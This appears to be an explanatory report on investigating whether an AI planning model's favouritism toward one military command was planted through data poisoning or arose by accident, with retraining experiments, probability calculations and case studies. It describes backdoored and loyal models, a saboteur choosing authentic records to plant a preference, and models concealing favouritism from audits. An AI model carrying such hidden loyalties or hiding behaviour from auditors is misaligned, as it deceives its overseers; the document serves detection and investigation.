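Switching the labels chosen by the ranking cut the harmful rate by 78 percent, but switching random labels cut it by 35 percent, so the ranking accounts for only part of the improvement. The published margins of error cover differences between test prompts, not between training runs. Removing 12,000 random pairs raised the rate to 8.2 percent, which suggests that the rate can move by about a point by chance. The drop to 2.9 percent is much larger. The $30 method was the weakest of the three when the researchers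 removed only 3,000 pairs, so it may be a poor choice for finding a few hundred forged records.

The developers had collected the answers from 20 language models and had GPT-4o grade them. The dataset recorded which model wrote each answer, so Xiao and Aranguri could see that a few models had supplied a disproportionate share of the top-ranked pairs. When they removed everything from the four most over-represented models, the harmful rate fell to between 1.2 and 3.3 percent, depending on the ranking method. If Harrow's staff had noted which assistant drafted each assessment, investigators could look in the same way for a preference inherited from one of those assistants. This check matters because a model can pass on a preference through text that seems unrelated to it.

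### When a plausible trace is wrong

Training examples that resemble a behaviour did not necessarily cause it. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the internal features behind emergent misalignment. Many were about villains, domination and abuse. But when the researchers cleaned up these documents and fine-tuned models on them, the most misaligned model gave misaligned answers only 4.6 percent of the time, and about a third of its answers were incoherent.

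They then had a language model write new questions and answers based on the same documents. Training on these produced up to 10.4 percent misaligned answers with far less incoherence, compared with 4.0 percent for the same model when the questions and answers were based on random documents. So the content contributed something, but an investigator who had stopped after the search would have blamed the documents themselves, which did not reproduce the effect and were nearly harmless, at least in fine-tuning.

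Attribution is even less reliable for reinforcement learning. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested it on a small Qwen model by rewarding the model for answering one nonsense word with another. Several attribution methods picked out the relevant training steps more than four times as often as chance. However, ranking the steps by gradient size alone, which ignores the behaviour, matched or beat the best of these methods in two of three runs. The methods had mostly found the steps in which the model was learning anything at all. Results for individual answers changed between runs, and even when Nautiyal drew new answers from the same trained model.

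Retraining gave clearer evidence. In an earlier, closely matched experiment, removing the rewarded answers from training lowered the share of test prompts that produced the nonsense word by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of other answers changed nothing. This is one researcher's work on a small model with a very simple behaviour, but it supports using attribution to find training answers that may have caused a behaviour, and retraining to test whether they did.

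### A retraining experiment for the Harrow model

Counterfactual retraining means training the model again with one part of the data removed or altered, to see whether the behaviour returns. Suppose the dataset's history shows that 600 of the 6,000 records arrived in one late batch, and many of them have high influence scores. Headquarters can then fine-tune fresh copies of the original model under four conditions:

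- Full data: all 6,000 records, with the original settings.
- Removal: the 5,400 other records, without the batch.
- Replacement: the 5,400 records plus 600 from the other three commands, matched to the batch in mission, urgency and priority. Staff would have to transcribe these from paper.
- Name swap: all 6,000 records, but with Harrow renamed as Calder, and Calder as Harrow, throughout the batch, including in headers, unit names and places.

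The staff then repeat the earlier matched-control test on each finished model, with 500 requests. The gap is the percentage of requests that get high priority under Harrow's name minus the percentage that get it under Calder's. For the model in use, the gap was 19 percentage points.

The staff should train several models per condition, each with a different random seed, a number that fixes chance events such as the order of the examples. In Nautiyal's main experiment, three runs with identical settings produced the nonsense word on 100, 40 and 70 percent of the test prompts. Suppose that the gaps of models trained under the same condition have a standard deviation of 4 points. With one model per condition, the standard error of the difference between two conditions is √(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 points, which is too large to distinguish a true difference of 5 points from noise. With ten models per condition,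 the standard error falls to √(4²/10 + 4²/10) ≈ 1.8 points, and a difference of 5 points is 2.8 standard errors. That takes forty training runs, which should be feasible with so few records. The staff should also train some models with 600 random records removed, to check whether losing any 600 records shrinks the gap.

The table gives invented average gaps for five possible outcomes. A negative number means that the models favour Calder.

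| Full data | Removal | Replacement | Name swap | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 3 | 2 | −12 | The batch makes the model favour whichever command it names |
| 19 | 17 | 6 | 3 | The whole archive is one-sided, and high-priority records naming other commands dilute the effect |
| 19 | 4 | 18 | 18 | The batch makes the model favour a type of mission, which it associates with Harrow because of the other records |
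| 19 | 18 | 19 | 18 | The batch is not needed, and the cause lies in the other records or the original model |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | The saved data and settings do not account for the model in use |

If retraining without the batch closes the gap and retraining with the names swapped reverses it, investigators know which records to compare with the paper originals. Priorities that differ from the originals would point to tampering. If the records are genuine, the next step is to find out why they arrived late and who asked for them.

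If the gap remains after the batch is removed, the batch could still be a cause. The bad-advice experiments suggest that the batch and the rest of the archive might each be enough to cause the favouritism alone. Training a few models on only the 600 records would test whether the batch is enough. The staff should also run the favouritism test on the original model before any fine-tuning, because a preference that was already there would remain in every condition.

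The most alarming outcome is that the gap never returns, even in models retrained on the full data. Somebody may have added records and deleted them after training, or replaced the finished weights with others. Somebody may also have saved the wrong version of the files by mistake. Investigators should check the access logs at once. If the gap returns in only four of the ten models trained on the full data, the records made the favouritism possible, and chance during training probably decided whether it appeared.

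Retraining on this scale is realistic only for fine-tuning. Vetter and colleagues could not afford to test whether the documents they found had shaped the models during pretraining. If the favouritism comes from pretraining, headquarters may have to rely on the developer's records.

### Choosing harmless records on purpose

Even a perfect retraining experiment can prove only that the data caused the loyalty, not whether someone chose the data for that purpose. In the OLMo 2 case, the conclusion that nobody planted the faulty pairs rests on how the developers built the dataset, which was by automatically grading answers from many models. If an employee had planted the same pairs, removing them would have lowered the harmful rate by the same amount.

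A saboteur who wants to use only authentic records could fine-tune private copies of the model on fifty different selections from Harrow's archive, measure the gap each time and recommend the selection with the largest gap. The forty official training runs would then give the same results as if a busy clerk had chosen those files. The automated search by Ye and colleagues suggests such a search would be practical.

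Investigators can still test the choice against its stated purpose. Suppose the request for data asked for complete records from the past five years, and 9,000 records in Harrow's archive qualify. The staff could draw 19 random selections of 6,000 from these, train several models on each, and compare the average gaps with the gap from the selection that headquarters used. If the effect on Harrow played no part in the choice, the real selection has a 1 in 20 chance of producing the largest gap. If it does, that is a reason to ask how someone chose the 6,000, but an innocent rule could have the same effect. For example, a clerk who picked the longest assessments might have picked the ones that argue hardest for Harrow. Reapplying the clerk's stated rule to the archive would show whether it yields the same records.

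This test can also miss sabotage that happened before the records were selected. If every selection from Harrow's archive produces a similar gap, there was nothing special about these 6,000 records, but a saboteur may have made the earlier decision to train a joint planning tool on one command's files.

### Who chose the records, why, and what they tested

To judge intent, investigators need records of who first suggested Harrow's archive, what alternatives the staff considered and who rejected them. If the project leader made a written request for complete digital files before anyone had looked at the archives, that fits an innocent choice, since only Harrow had such files. It would be more suspicious if someone had narrowed the request after learning which command would qualify, or had turned down an offer to transcribe Calder's records. Cost or a deadline could also explain that refusal,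 so investigators should check whether the budget or schedule was tight.

Tests can be the most revealing evidence. An honest team might compare how the model treats the two commands before putting it into use, find the gap and report it. A careless team would not make the comparison. A saboteur has a reason to make it, since he needs to know whether his selection worked, and to keep the result quiet. Logs of computer use might show dozens of short training runs that appear in no report, each followed by a test on pairs of requests under Harrow's and Calder's names. A conscientious officer looking for a fair selection could have made the same runs. Investigators can distinguish the two by which selection each recommended and whether they told anyone about the gap.

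The absence of tests from the records proves little, because staff often skip checks that nobody requires and a saboteur could run his experiments on a private computer. An officer who had read about unintended generalization might have foreseen the result, but so might any competent specialist on the project.

### Guidance on provenance, secrecy and contractors

Provenance is the record of where data came from, who changed them and which model learned from them. Governments have begun to give advice on this, including US-led guidance on AI data security in 2025. Banerjee and Aarne call for auditable records of which data a developer used and where they came from, strict access controls, and logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. They argue that the integrity of AI systems has received much less attention than the secrecy of their weights, and that no framework yet sets security levels for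 integrity. They want NIST, the US standards institute, to write voluntary levels because they doubt market incentives will produce the necessary work.

For the Harrow model, good provenance would begin with a cryptographic hash of every file, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents. The code changes if anyone alters a single character, so if the hashes from the day of approval match those from the day of training, nobody edited the records in between. They would also match if someone had forged the records before approval, so headquarters needs each file's history back to the command that wrote it. It also needs the files themselves, because a hash doesn't reveal their contents. Nautiyal's training logs contained only hashes of the model's answers, so the study had to generate new answers instead of examining the ones that had taught the behaviour. Headquarters should keep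 the exact text that entered training, the original weights, copies of the model from different stages, the settings and the random seeds.

Classified data make each of these steps harder. An investigator may be cleared to see Harrow's plans but not Calder's, and the replacement and name-swap conditions require someone to read and edit both. The staff must retrain on computers approved for the most secret record in the set, which limits how many runs they can do and who can repeat them. Security rules may also require the staff to destroy working copies when a project ends, including the only exact version of the training data. Hashes help a little, because an outsider can use them to confirm that a file is unchanged without reading it. To address the other difficulties, headquarters would need a small team with access to all four commands' records, appointed before anyone suspects a problem.

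When a contractor has trained the model, headquarters may own only the finished weights. Xiao and Aranguri could retrain OLMo 2 because its developers publish their post-training data, software and intermediate versions. Xiao and Aranguri know of no other recent, competitive open model whose developers do so. A defence ministry would have to require the same access in its contracts, including from subcontractors who clean or label the data. A firm whose employee is under suspicion has an interest in what its logs contain, so the ministry should receive copies as the work proceeds and store them where the firm cannot change them.

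## Weighing the evidence and deciding what to do

Many investigations will end with evidence that fits both explanations, though not equally well. The Harrow staff might have a lopsided test result, a late batch of records and an officer who cannot explain why he chose them. They have to decide what to do about the model, and about the people who built it, before the inquiry is over. They can use probability theory to combine the evidence, but the answer can depend heavily on numbers nobody has measured.

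### An illustrative calculation

The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is its probability if somebody planted the loyalty, divided by its probability if the loyalty arose by accident. Multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio gives the new odds:

odds of planting after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

As an illustration, suppose a staff assistant model seems loyal to one general. Investigators start with odds of 1 to 50, meaning they expect one planted loyalty for every 50 accidental ones. They run 20 matched tests, each asking the same question about the general and about a comparable rival. The model favours the general and never a rival. Assume that planted and accidental loyalties would favour the general equally often, so only the results for the rivals help tell them apart.

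If a planted loyalty misfires, meaning the model favours a rival, 1 percent of the time, the probability of 20 tests without a misfire is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. If an accidental loyalty misfires 19 percent of the time, the probability is 0.81²⁰, or about 0.015. The likelihood ratio is about 55, which raises the odds that the loyalty was planted from 1:50 to about 55:50, making planting about as likely as not.

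Both rates come from the models that Lamerton and Roger made loyal to a politician. The 19 percent rate comes from the less precisely trained model. Allowing for scoring errors lowers that rate to about 13 percent, which reduces the likelihood ratio to about 13 and the probability of planting to about 21 percent.

### Why the result is fragile

A small change in the assumed rate matters so much because the calculation raises it to the twentieth power. More tests would make the result even more sensitive to that rate. After 40 tests without a misfire, the probability of planting would be 98 percent if accidental loyalties misfire 19 percent of the time, and 78 percent if they misfire 13 percent of the time. Investigators would feel much surer without knowing any more about how accidental loyalties behave.

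The table shows what the same 20 tests imply under other assumptions, again starting from odds of 1 to 50. The first two rows use the two ends of the margin of error for the 19 percent figure, which Lamerton and Roger measured on only 100 conversations.

| Planted loyalty misfires | Accidental loyalty misfires | Likelihood ratio | Probability of planting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 27.8% | about 550 | 92% |
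| 1% | 12.5% | 12 | 19% |
| 1% | 1% | 1 | 2% |
| 21% | 19% | 0.6 | 1% |

A deeper problem is that researchers deliberately trained every model behind these rates. Lamerton and Roger gave their main models counterexamples, in which a user with extreme views talked about a different politician and the model refused to help. The model with the 19 percent rate saw no counterexamples. Although it is a plausible stand-in for an accident, since records chosen for convenience may not contain any either, it is actually an example of careless sabotage. If someone planted the general's loyalty just as carelessly, the expected rate is 19 percent under either explanation, and the tests cannot tell them apart.

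The last row of the table comes from a simpler backdoor in the same paper, in which a set phrase made the model declare its love for the politician. After about 1,000 training examples, the model also did this on 21 percent of prompts without the phrase, compared with 1 percent after 16,000 examples. These errors involved a missing phrase rather than a wrong politician, so they are only loosely comparable. Still, they show that how often a planted behaviour misfires can depend on how much the attacker trained the model.

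Accidental loyalties may also vary in how specific they are. One that a model picked up from thousands of articles about a famous person could be as specific as anything a saboteur would plant, because the articles are about nobody else. If one in ten accidental loyalties misfires only 1 percent of the time and the rest misfire 19 percent of the time, the likelihood ratio drops from 55 to below 9, and the probability that the loyalty was planted drops to about 15 percent. Further tests could never raise the ratio above ten, because a tenth of accidental loyalties would pass them as easily as a planted one. If half of accidental loyalties are that specific, the probability that the loyalty was planted is about 4 percent.

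The calculation also assumes that the 20 tests are independent. If they consist of four questions about each of five rivals, and the model always treats a given rival the same way, they provide only as much evidence as five independent tests. The likelihood ratio is then 2.7, and the probability of planting is about 5 percent.

No one has counted planted and accidental loyalties in real models either, so the starting odds are a guess. Starting odds of 1 to 5 that the loyalty was planted would have given a probability of 92 percent, while odds of 1 to 500 would have given 10 percent. Investigators can adjust the odds to the case, for example by lowering them when all the training data came from one command. But they would then be counting the one-sided data twice if they also treated it as separate evidence of an accident. Similarly, two tests that both measure specificity are not independent,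 so multiplying their ratios would exaggerate the result.

Evidence from the files can avoid some of these difficulties. Suppose the Harrow staff compare the late batch with the paper originals and find 12 priorities that differ, all higher in the digital copy. If copying errors were equally likely to raise or lower a priority, all 12 would go up about once in 4,096 cases. A forger working for Harrow would raise all 12 every time. If the odds of sabotage were 1 to 50 before this comparison, the ratio of about 4,000 would raise its probability to 99 percent, without any assumption about how accidental loyalties behave.

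The investigators would still have to check the assumption about copying errors. A data-entry form that filled in "high" by default would push every mistake the same way, and a clerk might have updated the digital copies after commanders raised the priorities. Other batches entered with the same form in the same office would show whether either had happened.

### Searching for a principal among many

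The example began with a suspicion about one general. An auditor with no suspect might test the model for loyalty to 200 people and organizations. If each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the auditor should expect about ten false alarms from a model that is loyal to nobody. If the model is loyal to one of them and the test catches it, about 11 names will be flagged, and one picked at random will have about a 9 percent chance of being the right one.

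A stricter test can reduce false alarms. If the auditor flags a name only when chance would produce the result once in 4,000 tests, the chance of any false alarm among the 200 names falls to about 5 percent. To keep an 80 percent chance of catching a real loyalty, the auditor would need about three times as many conversations for each name. Testing every name at the looser 5 percent threshold for each name, then retesting the flagged names with new prompts, usually takes fewer conversations. A retest at the same threshold would reduce the ten false alarms to an average of 0.5.

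Retesting removes only the false alarms caused by chance. A name that attracts favourable answers because it is famous will do so again, and the auditor will have found a real tendency but not sabotage. A report on the search should give the number of names tested as well as the name found. The same caution applies to CrowdStrike's comparison of 120 altered prompts with one plain prompt.

Rare targets cause similar trouble in a search of the training data. Lamerton and Roger took 100 random conversations from each of three mixtures of ordinary and poisoned training conversations, and had a language model rate each one from 1 to 5 for signs of tampering.

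| Share of conversations that were poisoned | Poisoned conversations among those rated 5 |
|---|---|
| 12.5% | 5 of 7 |
| 6.25% | 3 of 5 |
| 3.125% | 1 of 3 |

Most of the monitor's apparent decline as poisoning becomes rarer comes from the rarity itself. In all three mixtures, a top rating multiplied the odds of poisoning by between 15 and 23, though the counts are very small. Investigators can therefore treat a flagged record as a good place to start reading, even when it is more likely to be innocent than forged. The poisoned conversations encouraged political violence, so a language model could recognize them easily, but a transport request with a falsely raised priority would look like any other.

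### Accidents as cover for sabotage

If accidental loyalties are common, they could protect saboteurs. An officer whom a model repeatedly favours could reply that models often pick up odd preferences, and he would often be right. Colleagues who had seen a dozen harmless cases might not investigate the next one. In the illustrative calculation, making accidents ten times as common lowers the starting odds of planting from 1:50 to 1:500, and the same 20 tests then give a 10 percent probability of planting instead of 53 percent. Punishment would also deter less, since a saboteur could expect investigators to give him the benefit of the doubt.

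Concealment is evidence of sabotage even when accidental favouritism is common, because a model is unlikely to learn to hide anything from ordinary records. Suppose a model with a planted loyalty is 200 times as likely to hide its favouritism from audits as one with an accidental loyalty. If the odds of planting were 1 to 500 beforehand, finding such concealment would raise the probability of planting to about 29 percent. Concealment by people can be even stronger evidence, for example when an officer deletes the logs of his test runs on the day headquarters announces an inquiry.

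If a model's loyalty looks designed, an employee might explain it by saying that he had built a deliberately loyal model for research, and that its conversations leaked into the training data by mistake. Investigators can check this story by looking for the approval, stored model and dated files that a genuine project should have left, and by testing whether the leaked conversations match what the research model produces.

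The reply about concealment is weaker if the saboteur recommended authentic records, because he then has nothing in the model to hide. Headquarters should therefore try to prevent accidental loyalties even if it considers them fairly harmless. Balanced training data and routine checks for favouritism would make them rarer, so each remaining case would be more suspicious and would justify an inquiry.

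### How much proof each decision needs

Headquarters doesn't have to settle the cause before it does anything. It should act against a suspected saboteur when the expected harm of waiting exceeds the expected harm of acting:

p × M > (1 − p) × W, which is the same as p > W/(W + M)

If leaving a saboteur alone would do nine times as much harm as acting against someone innocent, headquarters should act once the probability of sabotage exceeds 10 percent. If acting against someone innocent would do 19 times as much harm as leaving a saboteur alone, it should wait until that probability exceeds 95 percent.

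The staff can withdraw the model without proving intent, because the favouritism sends aircraft to the wrong place whatever its cause. They need only show that it is real and large enough to matter. If they cannot do without the model during an operation, they could use it only for advice while officers rank the requests themselves, or remove the commands' names before requests reach the model. Removing names may not be enough if the model also responds to Harrow's headers or house style, so they would have to repeat the matched tests on the altered requests. Before making any of these changes, they should save the weights, prompts and logs.

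**Suspending access** to the training system requires only a little evidence of sabotage. A short suspension on full pay does limited harm to an innocent clerk, while a saboteur who keeps his access can alter the next model or destroy records. A threshold of about 10 percent seems reasonable. The illustrative result exceeds it whether accidental loyalties misfire 19 or 13 percent of the time, but not if half of them are as specific as planted ones. An unexplained batch of records would be stronger grounds for suspension. Headquarters can reduce the harm by suspending everyone who had the same access, setting an end date and stating that it has accused nobody.

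Accusing a person requires much more evidence, partly because the probability that a particular officer planted the loyalty can be far lower than the probability that somebody did. If the probability that somebody did is 53 percent and five people had equal opportunity, each has about an 11 percent chance of being guilty, assuming that any saboteur was one of the five and acted alone. Investigators need evidence that singles one of them out, such as messages about the plan or proof of who used an account to alter the files.

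To accuse a state, investigators must also show that the saboteur worked for it, rather than acting for money or out of private conviction. A foreign service may have left false traces that point to another country. A wrong accusation could also lead to sanctions or military retaliation, which a government cannot easily take back. A pattern in the model's answers, such as the one CrowdStrike reported in DeepSeek-R1, is not enough on its own to justify accusing a state.

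### The USS Iowa explosion

The US Navy faced a similar choice between accident and sabotage after an explosion in a gun turret of the battleship *Iowa* killed 47 men on 19 April 1989. According to *H-029-4*, an account by the Naval History and Heritage Command, the Navy concluded that someone had probably put a detonator between the bags of gunpowder. Its most senior officer, Admiral Carlisle Trost, wrote that the "preponderance of evidence" pointed to Clayton Hartwig, the captain of the centre gun, who died in the explosion. That standard requires only that a claim be more likely true than not.

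The case against Hartwig depended largely on ruling out accidents. The Navy said that its tests had excluded mechanical failure, friction and the other likely causes. It also cited traces of foreign material in the gun, which it took for the remains of a detonator. It treated as suspicious that Hartwig owned publications about explosives and had taken out life insurance naming a shipmate as beneficiary, but did not mention in its report that the policy was more than two years old. A sailor who had implicated him under intense questioning withdrew the statement, yet officials kept using it without disclosing that he had withdrawn it.

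Congress's audit agency, GAO, arranged for Sandia National Laboratories to review the technical evidence. GAO told Congress that Sandia had found calcium, one ingredient of the supposed detonator, easy to detect in another of the *Iowa*'s gun turrets and in the turrets of two other battleships. These other turrets were in effect matched controls. If turrets with no suspected bomb contain the same traces, finding them in the damaged turret does little to support the bomb theory.

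Sandia also tested whether the gun's mechanical rammer could have set off the powder by driving the bags too hard against the shell. The Navy had already tested this, but with bags filled mostly with wooden pellets. Sandia dropped bags of real powder to imitate the impact, and the powder exploded on the eighteenth test, in May 1990. The Navy stopped firing its 16-inch guns, GAO reported. The Navy's earlier failure to find an accidental cause had been weak evidence of sabotage, because its test could hardly have found this one. Similarly, Harrow investigators who retrain the model on a cleaned copy of the records may fail to reproduce the favouritism and wrongly conclude that someone tampered with the weights.

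Sandia showed only that an accident was possible. GAO's *U.S.S. Iowa Explosion* (1991) reports that Sandia could neither confirm nor disprove a deliberate act. In Sandia's tests, the powder seemed to ignite only when it was rammed fast and about 24 inches too far. The rammer on the *Iowa* had gone 21 inches too far, and nobody could establish why. In October 1991, the Navy's new chief, Admiral Frank Kelso, still said nobody had established a plausible accidental cause. But he also offered Hartwig's family his regrets and said there was no "clear and convincing proof" against Hartwig, a stricter standard than Trost had used.

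The Navy had also damaged its own evidence. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, crew members moved bodies without recording their exact positions and threw wreckage overboard. The Navy then lost track of the shells from the guns on either side until November 1990, when tests found the same fibres and chemicals on them as on the centre gun's shell. If investigators had examined these shells at the start, they might have rejected the detonator theory before naming anyone. A headquarters that deletes a suspect model to protect its users could lose its best comparison in the same way.

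### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Court papers from 2026 show how much the required proof can differ between excluding a supplier and calling it a saboteur. The US Department of Defense, which now uses the name Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to permit their use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In March, the department declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. The dispute was about restrictions Anthropic had stated openly, and neither side claimed to have found a planted loyalty.

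The government nevertheless centred its case on the possibility that a vendor might alter its model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, dated 2 March. Michael wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations, and that the model might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". Anthropic answered with evidence that it could not access or change a model once it was running on the department's systems. To change it, Anthropic would have to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers would test before use. S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon* reports that the government conceded at a March hearing that it had no evidence Anthropic could update the model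 without the department's consent.

The government later relied on its lack of trust in Anthropic, citing the company's public criticism and the questions one of its executives had asked about a military use of Claude. On 27 August, the court ruled for Anthropic. One of the two laws defines the risk as the chance that "an adversary may sabotage" a system, and the court found no "articulable basis" to suspect that Anthropic would do so. It added that many suppliers of defence software could secretly add unwanted functions, and that the department could stop using Claude under ordinary purchasing rules. It also held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech.

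The point about other suppliers is that an ability shared by honest and dishonest vendors has a likelihood ratio of one, so it isn't evidence of which kind a particular vendor is. It can still justify precautions against all of them. The tests before deployment are only partly reassuring, because auditors of deliberately altered models often miss what is hidden, and a vendor could plant a loyalty before delivery and never touch the model again.

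On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the other law by two votes to one. That law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training a model to refuse certain tasks as manipulation and did not require a bad motive. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but said the test was what the company did, not why. The government had by then dropped its claim about changes after deployment, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

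A headquarters could defend a similar rule for its own models, because it must be able to stop relying on a system whose behaviour it cannot accept. But the label "supply-chain risk" sounds like a finding of disloyalty even when the law behind it requires none, so an exclusion that needs no proof of motive can damage a supplier much as an accusation would. The headquarters could avoid this by stating in its notice what the model did and that it has made no finding about intent.

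The appeal ruling may not be final. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).
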